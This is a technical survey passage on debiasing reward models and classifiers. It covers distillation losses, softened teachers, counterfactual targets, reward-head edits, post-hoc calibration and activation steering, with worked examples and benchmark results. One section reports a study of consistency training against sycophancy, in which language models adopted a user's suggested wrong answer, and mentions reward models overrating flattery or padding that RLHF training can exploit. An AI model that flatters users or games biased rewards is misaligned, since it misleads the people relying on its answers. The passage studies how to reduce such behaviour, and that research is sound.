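Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, reach distillation from another direction. When a company updates a classifier, it may want to limit churn, the difference between the old and new predictions, because people often have to check which model was right when the two disagree. Jiang and colleagues look for the most accurate classifier whose average divergence from the old one stays within a limit. They prove that the answer is a mixture:

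new probability = α × true probability + (1 − α) × old probability,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the limit. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but training on labels mixed with the old predictions in the same proportions leads to the same classifier. If the old model gives a class 90%, the true figure is 60% and α is one third, the new model gives it 80%. In debiasing, the penalty takes the place of the labels as the reason to move, and distillation still limits the distance. The limit applies to probabilities, however, and doesn't directly cap the number of changed decisions.

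The paper also shows why copying the old model only where it agrees with the label, as the earlier anchor loss did, can be a mistake. Suppose the old model correctly gives two classes probabilities of 60% and 40%. The label will then disagree with the model's first choice 40% of the time. In one setting of the anchor loss, the old prediction gets half the weight where the two agree, and the label gets all the weight elsewhere. The best new model then gives 48% and 52%, so it picks the wrong class. Distillation on all the examples recovers 60% and 40%. The anchor loss also did considerably worse in the paper's experiments.

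### What closeness guarantees

If each label is a number on the same scale as the scores, closeness to the old scores limits the loss of accuracy. Root-mean-square (RMS) differences obey the triangle inequality, as distances do, so on the same data

new error ≤ old error + distance between the two models,

where all three are RMS values. Suppose the original model's error is 0.8 points and the modified model is 0.3 points away from it. The new error is then at most 1.1. It can't be less than 0.5 either, since the inequality works in both directions. The worst case occurs only when every change enlarges an existing error in proportion to its size. If the changes are unrelated to the old errors, the new error is √(0.8² + 0.3²), or about 0.85. If the bias was a real source of error and the changes remove it, the error falls.

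For preference labels, the average Bradley-Terry loss can rise by no more than the average absolute change in the score gap, because the loss for a pair never changes faster than its gap.

These guarantees hold only on average and only for the kind of data on which the developer measured the distance. An RMS distance of 0.3 could mean that every score moved by 0.3 points, or that 1% of the scores moved by three points and the rest stayed the same. The second case is worse for RLHF if the scores that moved went up without good reason, because training can make those rare answers common. The bound also doesn't show whether the model still ranks answers in the same order.

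### Copying scores, gaps or order

The squared error on individual scores is the simplest distillation term, but it penalises some harmless changes. If the original model scores three answers to a prompt 2.0, 1.8 and −3.0, a modified model that scores them 3.0, 2.8 and −2.0 makes exactly the same comparisons but has an average squared error of 1. Copying the gaps between scores avoids this penalty. In the table, Δf is f(x₁) − f(x₂), the original model's score gap between two answers to one prompt, and Δg is the modified model's gap.

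| What the loss copies | Formula | Ignores a shift for the whole prompt | Ignores a rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | (g − f)² | No | No |
| Score gaps | (Δg − Δf)² | Yes | No |
| Preference probabilities | KL divergence of σ(Δg) from σ(Δf) | Yes | No |
| Correlation within a prompt | 1 − ρ(g, f) | Yes | Yes |
| Order | −log σ(Δg), where f prefers x₁ | Yes | Only of the old scores |

Copying gaps is like copying scores while letting each prompt's scores shift by any constant. For independently drawn answers to one prompt, the average squared error on gaps is twice the variance of g − f. The average squared error on scores is that variance plus the square of the mean of g − f.

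This freedom is usually welcome in a reward model, whose training already leaves the constant undetermined. It doesn't suit a translation metric that people use to compare scores across texts, or a credit model with a fixed cut-off, where adding a point to every score would change who gets a loan.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) uses the squared error on gaps to distil a reward model into a language model. It proves that a perfect match gives the optimal language model for those rewards, provided the training pairs cover every prompt and every possible answer. No real dataset covers them all, so the language model may differ from the reward model on answers unlike those in the training data.

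The gaps between scores also contain information that their order leaves out. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on scores that large language models gave to answers. Accuracy on RewardBench was higher when the model was trained with squared error on the gaps than with labels that recorded only which answer was better. It rose from 70.3% to 72.7% with GPT-4o as the teacher, and from 71.8% to 75.7% with Qwen3-14B. The teachers weren't reward models and the study had no debiasing penalty, so it supports only the choice of loss.

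Rescaling the scores is harmless when a developer uses them only to pick the best of several answers. But in RLHF, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point, so training favours high-scoring answers more strongly. A loss that ignores scale also lets a model lower a covariance penalty by shrinking its scores, so a developer should pair such a loss with a correlation penalty instead.

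The order loss discards the margins, as preference labels do, and keeps rewarding larger gaps even between answers that the original model scored almost equally. It makes sense when the developer trusts the original model's rankings but not its margins.

### Outlying scores

With squared error, a difference of 10 points counts as much as 100 differences of one point, so a few odd teacher scores can dominate training. This matters less for a student that starts as an exact copy of the teacher than for a smaller student or one whose scores have already moved away from the teacher's.

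One remedy is the Huber loss, which equals ½d² for differences d of up to one point and |d| − ½ for larger ones. For a difference of four points, the loss is 3.5 instead of the 8 that ½d² would give, and its gradient is a quarter as large. Copying preference probabilities also limits the effect of large differences, because score gaps of 10 and 50 points both give probabilities close to 0 or 1. For small changes in the gap, the KL divergence is about ½ p(1 − p)(Δg − Δf)², so the same change adds about 38 times as much to the loss for a tied pair as for a pair five points apart.

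The Huber loss makes a bias easier to remove than squared error does, because its pull toward the original scores is bounded. If the original model gives a padded answer four extra points, removing them moves the score far from the original, and squared error penalizes large changes most heavily. The Huber loss penalizes them less, but it also does less to preserve the large, justified gap between a correct answer and nonsense.

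Other methods try to identify which scores are wrong. *An Efficient Method of Training Small Models for Regression Problems* (2020) compares the teacher's prediction with the label. The student learns from the label when the two are close. When they are far apart, the method treats the label as noise and the student learns from the teacher. *REDistill* (2026), which deals with classifiers, instead treats the teacher's predictions as noisy and gives less weight to those that look unreliable. Both approaches can be right, but a disagreement between the teacher and the label doesn't alone show which one is wrong. In debiasing, the teacher's errors are also systematic, so the biased scores may not look like outliers.

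### Softening a biased teacher

The larger difficulty is that the distillation term trains the student to copy the bias that the debiasing term is removing. Changing the distillation target can reduce this conflict. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) did this for language understanding with BERT, a small model by current standards. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models had learned to answer "yes" whenever the two sentences shared most of their words, which gives the wrong answer for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

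The researchers first trained a simple bias-only model using only features such as word overlap. Let b be the probability it gives to the correct label. They raised each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − b, rescaled them to add up to one, and trained the student on the result. Suppose the teacher gives three labels 95%, 4% and 1%. If word overlap alone makes the correct label obvious, with b = 0.9, the targets become 42%, 31% and 27%. With b = 0.2, they are 90%, 7% and 2%. The student still learns from every example, but its targets are much less confident on examples that the bias-only model can already answer.

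Accuracy on HANS, a test set built so that the shortcut fails, rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, while accuracy on the ordinary development set stayed at 84.3%. A rival method that gave less weight to biased examples did equally well on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the ordinary set. Part of the gain came from distillation, since copying the teacher's unsoftened scores raised accuracy on HANS to 64.4%.

The method did much worse at recognising whether two questions mean the same thing. On question pairs with similar words but different meanings, accuracy rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on ordinary duplicate questions fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. Utama and colleagues found that the bias-only model was right with more than 80% confidence on 53% of the training examples, compared with 12% in the sentence task. Most of the softened targets were therefore close to uniform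 and gave the student little to learn from, so softening works only when the bias is no help on a fair number of examples.

The bias-only model also requires knowing the bias in advance. A follow-up paper, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), replaced it with a copy of the main model trained for several rounds on a small sample. Such a model learns shortcuts before it learns the real task. Accuracy on HANS was 67.7% with this substitute, 69.1% for the version given the bias in advance, and 61.5% with ordinary training.

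For a comparison between two answers, the softening formula multiplies the original model's score gap by 1 − b. If the original model scores a long answer three points above a short one and a length-only model assigns 90% probability to the same choice (b = 0.9), the target gap is 0.3.

It matters which choice b refers to, though. Suppose the short answer is better but the original model prefers the long one. The length-only model gives the correct choice a low probability, so Utama and colleagues' formula leaves the mistaken gap almost unchanged. Their teacher had been trained on the same labelled examples and presumably got most of them right, but a reward model may not. It would probably be better to define b as the length-only model's confidence in the original model's choice, which also removes the need for labels. Even so, softening can only shrink a wrong preference, not reverse it.

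### Using the neutral version's score

For a counterfactual pair, there is a more direct solution. Let x be a plain answer and x′ the same answer with padding, and suppose the original model scores them 3 and 4. Copying both scores while penalising the gap, with equal weights, means minimising

(g(x) − 3)² + (g(x′) − 4)² + (g(x) − g(x′))².

The best scores are 3.33 and 3.67, so a third of the bias remains and the plain answer's score has changed unnecessarily. If the developer uses 3 as the target for both versions, distillation and debiasing no longer conflict, and the best score for both is 3.

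Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on language models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They took multiple-choice questions and added a remark in which the user favours a wrong answer. They then trained the model to respond to the altered question with its own response to the plain one. For comparison, they trained other copies on responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested wrong answer and its accuracy on the same test without suggestions.

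| Model | Training targets | Avoided the suggestion | Accuracy without suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Its own responses | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Its own responses | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses | 81.4% | 66.4% |

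The models' own responses did better on both measures, and the older model's responses badly damaged Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is a good reason to distil from the model being repaired instead of a convenient substitute. The measure of sycophancy is a little crude, since a model may choose the suggested answer by mistake, not because of the suggestion. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), a later comparison of four such methods, corrects for this by subtracting the rate at which the model gives the same answer without the suggestion.

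Irpan and colleagues also tried copying the model's internal activations for the plain question instead of its response. This reduced sycophancy about as well, so a developer probably doesn't need to match the activations. Training on responses made the answers to the two versions of the question more alike, even though it moved their activations further apart.

*reWordBench* (2025) presents a benchmark and a method for training reward models. The method fits each answer's score to its label and penalises the squared difference between that score and the score of a paraphrase of the answer. Replacing the label with the original model's score would turn this into distillation with a neutral target. The reward models became more robust as the penalty grew, and training on paraphrases alone also made them more robust to other kinds of alteration.

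Copying the score of a neutral version is risky because that score may be wrong. Irpan and colleagues warn that their method assumes the model behaves well on the unaltered prompt and could otherwise make it consistently unsafe. Likewise, if a reward model overrates a plain but wrong answer, training will carry that error over to every padded version. Some attributes also have no neutral value, such as length or the appearance of a face, whereas an answer can be written without flattery. For these attributes, the developer could make several versions and train the model to give them all their average score, though this builds the average bonus into every score.

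### Copying only where the bias is inactive

A developer without counterfactual pairs can still choose which comparisons to copy. If the original score is quality plus a bonus that depends only on length, the gap between two answers of the same length contains no length bias, so it is safe to copy. For example, two short answers might score 2 and 4, and two long answers of matching quality might score 5 and 7 because of a three-point length bonus. Scores of 2, 4, 2 and 4 remove the bonus and preserve both same-length gaps. If the developer tried to copy all the gaps, these corrected scores would incur a squared error of 9 on each of the four comparisons between a short and a long answer.

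If the new model copies only the score gaps between answers of the same length, nothing from the original model constrains how short answers compare with long ones. Scores of 2, 4, 0 and 2 would fit those gaps just as well. The debiasing term has to determine that comparison, and if it equalizes the averages for short and long answers, it will also remove any real advantage of the longer answers. The approach also fails if the bonus depends on something other than length, such as the subject of the question. However, selecting by length avoids the problem with the anchor loss, which selected examples by whether a noisy label happened to agree.

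Another option is to use several teachers with different biases. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* tests this on summaries. It trains five reward models as teachers, each on data with a different share of pairs in which people preferred the longer summary (20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80%). The language model then learns from whichever teacher it already matches best, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. When the training data favoured short summaries, this did better than learning from a single teacher or directly from the preferences. When the data strongly favoured long ones, a single teacher did best. Another reward model that favoured long summaries judged the results, so the experiment shows resistance to a shift in the data more than removal of length bias.

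### When labels are better

Averaging labels reduces their random errors. Suppose individual ratings of a certain kind of answer are typically off by two points in random directions, while the original model always overrates such answers by one point. The average of four independent ratings is about as accurate as the model, and the average of 100 is typically off by only 0.2 points. Distilling more of the model's scores would not reduce its error, because the error is the same in every score. Old scores are therefore most useful where labels are few and the original model is accurate.

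Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that human labels still help when a strong teacher is available. With GPT-4o as the teacher, their full method reached 79.5% accuracy on RewardBench without human labels and 83.6% with them. With Qwen3-14B, the figures were 80.2% and 84.5%. The labels may not account for the whole difference, because the two versions also used different answers, and the labelled one kept only pairs on which the teacher and the labels agreed. That filter could hurt debiasing, because it discards the pairs in which the labels would have corrected the teacher.

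When only a few new labels can be collected, they are best used where the bias affects the original scores and may make them wrong, such as on short answers that the original model ranks below long ones. Raters need either instructions to ignore the biasing attribute, such as length, or facts they can check the answers against, since otherwise they may repeat the bias. The original model's scores can serve as labels for the remaining examples.

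## Choosing how much of the model to change

After choosing a penalty and a target to copy, the developer decides which parameters training can change. These can range from two constants added outside the model to every weight in the network. Making more parameters trainable lets training remove subtler biases, but it also allows changes that neither part of the loss measures, and it usually requires more access to the model.

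### Adding a correction to the score

The smallest change is to keep the original model as it is and add a simple function of the bias attribute to its output. Mannering and colleagues do this to reduce the effect of facial attractiveness on the scores of image reward models.

In a first test of whether attractiveness affects people's judgements of image quality, 47 participants ranked sets of four faces. They were led to believe that AI had generated every image, but two faces in each set were real photographs. Comparing only the two photographs removes most differences in image quality, yet participants still tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. The effect appeared when they ranked by image fidelity (p = 0.0018) and was stronger when they ranked by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the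 rankings may have influenced the ratings.

Leaderboards turn such comparisons into Elo ratings. The researchers simulated a contest between photographs with an average attractiveness rating of 34 out of 100 and AI-generated faces with an average of 68. The AI-generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead. When the photographs were more attractive, averaging 64 against 54, they led by only 12 points. The researchers chose these match-ups to expose a weakness, so the results don't measure the distortion in any real leaderboard.

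Reward models trained on human choices showed the same bias. The researchers edited 100 faces along 40 attributes, such as hair colour and face shape, and correlated the strength of each edit with the score. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of all 40 for four of the five preference-trained models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30. Editing attractiveness may also change other parts of an image, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness on unedited photographs, at 0.35.

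The bias can override a prompt. The researchers asked the image generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted the images to raise their HPSv2.1 scores. Average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They want the score to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. In the notation used so far, the modified score is

g(x) = f(x) + β₀A + β₁,

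where A is the predicted attractiveness of the face. Training chooses β₀ and β₁ to minimise the squared distance between g and f plus λ times the mutual information between g and A. The researchers set λ to 8 times the variance of the original scores. The distance is in squared score units and mutual information has no units, so this choice keeps the balance the same if someone rescales the scores.

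They generated 10,000 faces with each of five image generators. For each generator and reward model, they fitted the two constants on 1,000 images and tested them on the other 9,000. With HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and predicted attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of generator and reward model, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

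The scores don't have to change much. Completely removing a correlation of ρ with a linear correction changes the scores by ρ standard deviations (root mean square), which is 0.33 here. Reducing the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09 takes a change of about 0.24 standard deviations.

Mutual information can detect curved relationships, but this correction can only add a straight line. Since β₁ shifts all the scores equally, only the slope β₀ can reduce the dependence. An ordinary regression of score on attractiveness would probably find a similar slope with much less work.

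Fitting the constants separately for each generator also limits how much the correction can change a leaderboard. Because β₁ doesn't affect the mutual information, training sets it to minimise the distance from the old scores, which makes the average correction zero. Each generator's average score therefore stays almost the same. If one generator scores higher than another only because its faces are more attractive, it keeps that advantage. Fitting one pair of constants to images from all the generators together would avoid this.

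The correction also needs an attractiveness estimate for every new image. The researchers' predictor agreed with human labels of "attractive" or "not attractive" 81% of the time on one dataset, and they acknowledge that the corrected scores inherit its biases. Because they used the same predictor to fit and test the correction, the scores' correlation with attractiveness as judged by people may have fallen less than they measured.

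They report that the scores kept a similar range, but they did not measure whether the corrected scores still agreed with human judgements of image quality. This matters because a visible defect, such as a misshapen eye, can make both the face less attractive and the image worse. A correction that raises the scores of unattractive faces would then offset part of the penalty for the defect.

### Learning a correction from the input

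A correction learned from the input itself, such as FRAPPÉ's additive correction, can work without the attribute at scoring time. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) proposes RBMD, which rescales the output rather than adding to it. RBMD works on binary classifiers that output a probability. The paper gives insurance pricing as an example of where small changes matter, because experts have already reviewed the existing predictions.

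If ℓ(x) is the original model's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no", the new probability is

g(x) = σ(r(x) × ℓ(x)),

where a small neural network computes the multiplier r(x). The network minimises

label loss − λ₁ × (an adversary's loss) + λ₂ × average of (r(x) − 1)².

The adversary is trained to predict the sensitive attribute, such as race, from the new output. The last term serves as distillation, since a multiplier of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged.

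Suppose the original probability is 60%. Multiplying the log-odds by 2 raises it to 69% and multiplying them by 0.5 lowers it to 55%, but only a negative multiplier can take it below 50%. Reversing a decision therefore adds at least 1 to the last term, whether the original probability was 51% or 95%, so RBMD's penalty works somewhat like a count of reversed decisions. A squared penalty on an additive change to the log-odds would be almost zero for reversing the decision at 51% and very large for reversing the one at 95%.

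Di Gennaro and colleagues tested RBMD on two datasets, one about law students and one about criminal defendants, with race as the sensitive attribute. Among models with similar accuracy and fairness, RBMD changed the fewest predictions. LPP, another method that doesn't need the attribute to make predictions, had a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the law data and about the same trade-off on the defendant data. A version of LPP that did use the attribute had a better trade-off than RBMD on both. Simple decision trees described fairly well whose predictions RBMD had changed, which would help anyone reviewing the changes.

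Multiplying scores works for log-odds, where zero means an even chance, but a reward model's zero is arbitrary. Increasing a score of 2 by 10% adds 0.2 points. If every score were 100 points higher, the same 10% increase would add 10.2 points. A developer would instead have to centre the scores for each prompt or rescale the gaps between answers.

A small correction network is also enough when the input is a table with a few columns about each person. But judging how much flattery an answer contains requires reading it, so a separate correction for a reward model might need another language model. Using the representation that the reward model has already computed takes less compute.

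### Editing the reward head

The reward head is the linear layer that turns a reward model's internal representation, h(x), into a score, w · h(x) + b. *BiasReducer* changes only the weights w.

Liu and colleagues consider seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They train an encoder to find a signal for each one in the reward model's representations, using measured differences between answers and, for most attributes, rewrites that increase or reduce the attribute. For each attribute they compute C, the covariance between h and the signal. The edited weights are

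w′ = w − s × (w · C / C · C) × C,

where s is the strength of the edit. At s = 1, the score has no covariance with the signal. A smaller s removes part of it, and a larger one reverses it.

For example, suppose h contains only two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, with weights of 2 and 1. If C is (1, 3), longer answers also tend to be more correct. At full strength, the edit changes the weights to 1.5 and −0.5, which reduces the reward for correctness and penalises length, even though the developer may only have wanted to stop rewarding length.

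To limit such damage, Liu and colleagues try several strengths on labelled preference pairs. They keep the strength that changes the scores most without lowering preference accuracy by more than two percentage points on 13,172 held-out pairs. This limit takes the place of a distillation term, but it favours the largest change allowed rather than the smallest change that removes the bias. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so the margins between answers can change a lot without lowering accuracy.

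For a new dataset, the method selects up to four edits without using preference labels. It ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. The combined edit must stay within the same two-point budget.

Editing one layer raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard, from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. Surprisingly, this was better than further training of the whole model with a version of RRM, which reached 56.8%, 37.6% and 71.6%. The first two benchmarks contain only pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style or people preferred the shorter one, so a model with a strong bias against long, formatted answers would also do well on both. The accuracy budget makes a complete reversal of the bias unlikely but doesn't rule out a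 partial one.

Results from reinforcement learning are more reassuring. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on scores from one of the reward models. Its answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training on the original scores and 285 after training on the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality at an average of 4.24, 4.29 and 4.53 out of 10, respectively. With a Llama model, the edited scores also led to shorter answers, but quality was about the same as with the original scores (4.01 against 4.02).

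A developer could also choose the head by distillation. Let C now be the covariance between h and the measured attribute A, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of h. If the penalty is the squared covariance between score and attribute, and the constant b is free to adjust, the best weights are

w′ = w − k Σ⁻¹C, where k = λ(w · C) / (1 + λ C · Σ⁻¹C).

Apart from a constant, Σ⁻¹C · h(x) is the best linear estimate of the attribute from the model's representation. The new head therefore subtracts a multiple of the estimated attribute from the old score. Mannering and colleagues' correction has the same form, but here the reward model supplies the estimate, so nobody has to measure the attribute when the model is used. BiasReducer's formula leaves out Σ⁻¹. At full strength, it therefore removes the covariance with the smallest possible change to the weights, but not necessarily the smallest change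 to the scores.

A new head only computes a weighted sum of the entries of h, so it can't correct a bias whose direction depends on the type of question unless h already contains a signal for that combination.

### Retraining the whole network

Retraining every layer can change the representation itself. *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) does this for image classifiers. The student has the same architecture as its teacher and learns from the teacher's internal features, class labels, and labels for the groups it should treat alike.

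Jung and colleagues rejected the obvious approach of using one loss term for distillation and another for fairness. Copying a biased teacher can work against the fairness term, which creates a further trade-off and another weight to tune.

A single loss term can replace separate terms for transferring what the teacher has learned and bringing the groups closer together. For each class, the student learns to match every group's features to the distribution of the teacher's features pooled across all groups. The loss is the sum of the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between each group's student features and that pooled distribution. Because all the groups share the same target, moving them toward it also brings them closer to each other.

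A simplified case with one number per group shows why. If two groups average 3 and 5 and their shared target is 4, the squared distances to the target add up to 2. That sum reaches zero only if both groups average 4, which also closes the gap. Copying each group's old average would have preserved the gap. For the same reason, both members of a counterfactual pair get the same target score.

Jung and colleagues tested this on three tasks: recognising objects when half the classes appeared mostly in colour and the rest mostly in grey; estimating people's age group, with race as the sensitive attribute; and predicting whether annotators had labelled a face attractive, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Each cell gives accuracy, then the largest difference between groups in the chance of recognising a class correctly, in percentage points.

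| Training method | Objects | Age group | Attractiveness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6% / 31.3 | 74.5% / 39.3 | 78.3% / 21.8 |
| Balanced sampling | 82.7% / 7.1 | 75.2% / 38.5 | 79.7% / 5.2 |
| Balanced sampling and ordinary distillation | 82.3% / 20.4 | 76.1% / 37.5 | 80.0% / 8.3 |
| Adversary and ordinary distillation | 79.3% / 33.3 | 69.5% / 32.5 | 80.3% / 4.1 |
| MMD between groups, no teacher | 82.5% / 6.2 | 72.4% / 35.0 | 79.8% / 3.0 |
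| Single distillation and fairness term | 82.8% / 6.1 | 74.7% / 28.5 | 80.2% / 5.9 |

Copying a biased teacher can restore a bias, as it did in the object task. Balanced sampling, which draws equally from every combination of class and group, reduced the largest gap from 31.3 points to 7.1. Adding ordinary distillation from the biased teacher raised it again to 20.4. The single combined term avoided this increase, but it also used balanced sampling and did only slightly better than the version without a teacher. Distillation helped most in the age task, where it improved both accuracy and fairness. In the third task, two separate terms did slightly better than the combined one.

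The single term would be hard to use on a reward model without labels. It compares whole distributions, so it could reach zero even if the student swapped the features of two answers in the same group and class. In Jung and colleagues' method, the label loss prevents such swaps. Ordinary distillation also prevents them, by comparing each answer's new score with its old one.

FRD, the method in *Debias the Black-box* (Zhu, Si and colleagues, 2022), uses a larger teacher model's scores to train a small student model to rank search results. It has three separate loss terms: one trains the student to match the scores near the top of the teacher's list, another keeps lower results from rising too far, and a third, multiplied by λ, penalises unfair exposure.

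Exposure is the expected attention a result gets at its position in the list. Suppose the first position has an exposure of 1 and the second 0.5, and two documents have relevance values of 10 and 9. Always ranking the more relevant document first gives it twice the attention for being only slightly more relevant. FRD treats the scores as probabilities for a random ranking and penalises differences between each document's share of exposure and its share of relevance. In this example, the fair solution ranks the more relevant document first about 58% of the time.

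The table compares FRD with RankDistil, which has a similar distillation loss but no fairness term. Each cell gives ranking quality, measured by NDCG on the top five results (higher is better), followed by unfairness in exposure (lower is better). The unfairness figures are comparable only within a dataset.

| Model | MSLR-WEB30K | Yahoo | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.467 / 0.080 | 0.722 / 0.647 | 0.628 / 0.013 |
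| RankDistil | 0.457 / 0.076 | 0.710 / 0.625 | 0.481 / 0.012 |
| FRD | 0.455 / 0.059 | 0.706 / 0.550 | 0.487 / 0.007 |

On Istella, both students ranked results much worse than the teacher. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the students' small size. The fairness term can't be the reason, because RankDistil did just as badly without it. Someone who wants to remove a bias without making the model smaller can avoid this drop in ranking quality by starting from a full copy of the model.

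FRD can learn from a model when only its scores are available, although the fairness term also uses a relevance value taken from each document's label. Zhu and colleagues suggest that FRD can reduce bias involving many attributes because none of them has to be specified. That holds only if the relevance values are unbiased. If they favour long documents, distributing exposure in proportion to relevance still favours long documents.

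### Subtracting a fitted curve

Some corrections adjust the scores without training a new scoring model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how the average score changes with length and subtracts the resulting curve. If answers of about 500 characters average 2 points and answers of about 1,500 characters average 3, a 1,500-character answer loses one point relative to a 500-character one. The method fits a line around each length, giving answers of similar length the most weight, so the curve can bend. It needs only scores and lengths, and calibrating 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

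Across 33 reward models, the average absolute correlation between length and score on RewardBench fell from 0.293 to 0.023. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character reduced it only to 0.209, partly because the same penalty can be too small for one model's scale and too large for another's. Combining the fixed penalty with the curve raised the average RewardBench score by 3.11 points.

Huang and colleagues assume that the true difference in quality between two answers averages zero, whatever their lengths. The method therefore removes any real advantage of longer answers along with the bias.

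This correction is the exact solution to the two-part objective when D is the variance, across lengths, of the average score at each length. Any change to the scores consists of a part that depends only on length and a part that averages zero at every length. The second part can't reduce D, but it increases the distance from the old scores, so the best solution doesn't include it. The best model subtracts λ / (1 + λ) of the curve, which is half of it at λ = 1 and 90% at λ = 9. Retraining the whole network with this penalty could at best reproduce the same result.

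Changing more of the model is worthwhile when the attribute is unavailable at scoring time, or when the penalty applies to more than average scores, for example by tying the scores of matched answers together.

### Suppressing signals inside the model

Two other methods keep the weights fixed and change the model's internal activations each time it scores an answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, which looks for neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, the number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. It then replaces each neuron's activity with that neuron's median over 500 examples, so the value is the same for every answer, whether it is long or short.

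In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's activations as a small number of active features chosen from many thousands. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one without. They found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to formatting, set them to zero and converted the rest back into activations.

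Both studies used RM-Bench. In its Easy pairs the better answer has the more elaborate style, in its Hard pairs the better answer has the plainer style, and in its Normal pairs both answers have the same style. The Easy pairs therefore serve as the biased subset and the Hard pairs as the unbiased one. The first four rows show Shinoda and colleagues' results for one reward model, FsfairX, and the last two are averages of Sun and colleagues' results for six Llama-based models.

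| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX | Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX | Post-hoc calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| Six models | None | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Six models | SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |

Post-hoc calibration reversed the bias here. The calibrated model did 20 points better when the correct answer was plain than when it was elaborate. On RewardBench, the same correction raised accuracy from 77.9% to 86.0% on pairs in which the better answer was shorter and lowered it only from 95.1% to 93.5% on pairs in which the better answer was longer. The reversal may have occurred because the curve compares answers to different prompts. If prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores, the curve will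 overstate how much lengthening an answer to a given prompt raises its score.

CIRM hardly changed the results. FsfairX still did 40 points better on Easy pairs than on Hard ones, although Shinoda and colleagues present CIRM as a way to avoid the usual trade-off between biased and unbiased subsets. When FsfairX chose among several answers to the same prompts, the longer answer won 63.2% of the time before the correction and 63.4% after it. The search for the best settings had selected only 0.085% of FsfairX's neurons. In a second reward model, GRM, it selected 1.7%, and the share of longer winners fell from 54.9% to 51.7%.

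Even so, language models trained on CIRM's choices often improved. With GRM as the reward model, CIRM raised a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against a fixed opponent from 37.5% to 41.9%, and its unadjusted win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%. The fixed length penalty raised the adjusted rate more, to 44.5%, but lowered the unadjusted rate to 40.2%. CIRM's gains with a Gemma model were smaller, and that model's unadjusted win rate fell slightly with GRM.

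SteerRM had a clearer effect on the scores. It reduced the difference between Easy and Hard accuracy from 42 points to 30, and lowered accuracy by about one point on Normal pairs, where style can't help. Sun and colleagues also used the method on politeness. Adding polite phrases to the worse answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and SteerRM raised it to 66.0%.

The features need to suit the particular reward model. Sun and colleagues found formatting features in one reward model and suppressed the same features in another, Tulu, which is built on the same language model. Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on Hard pairs but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy pairs and from 73.8% to 63.4% on Normal pairs. SteerRM also needs an existing sparse autoencoder for the underlying language model, and the one Sun and colleagues used reconstructed the reward models' activations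 well only in the first ten layers.

Sun and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the activations. Average accuracy across the six models fell from 69.5% to 51.5%, about the level of guessing. They conclude that formatting and content are too entangled to separate without a sparse autoencoder. That may be right, but they subtracted the same amount from every answer, including plain ones, at every layer they edited. Removing only as much of the formatting signal as each answer contains would have been a fairer comparison.

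The choice among these methods depends partly on what the developer can see and measure. In the table, "labels" means human judgements or true outcomes, not measurements of the bias attribute.

| Method | Access to the original model | Attribute needed at use? | Labels needed? | Bias it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter correction | Scores | Yes | No | A straight-line link with one measured attribute |
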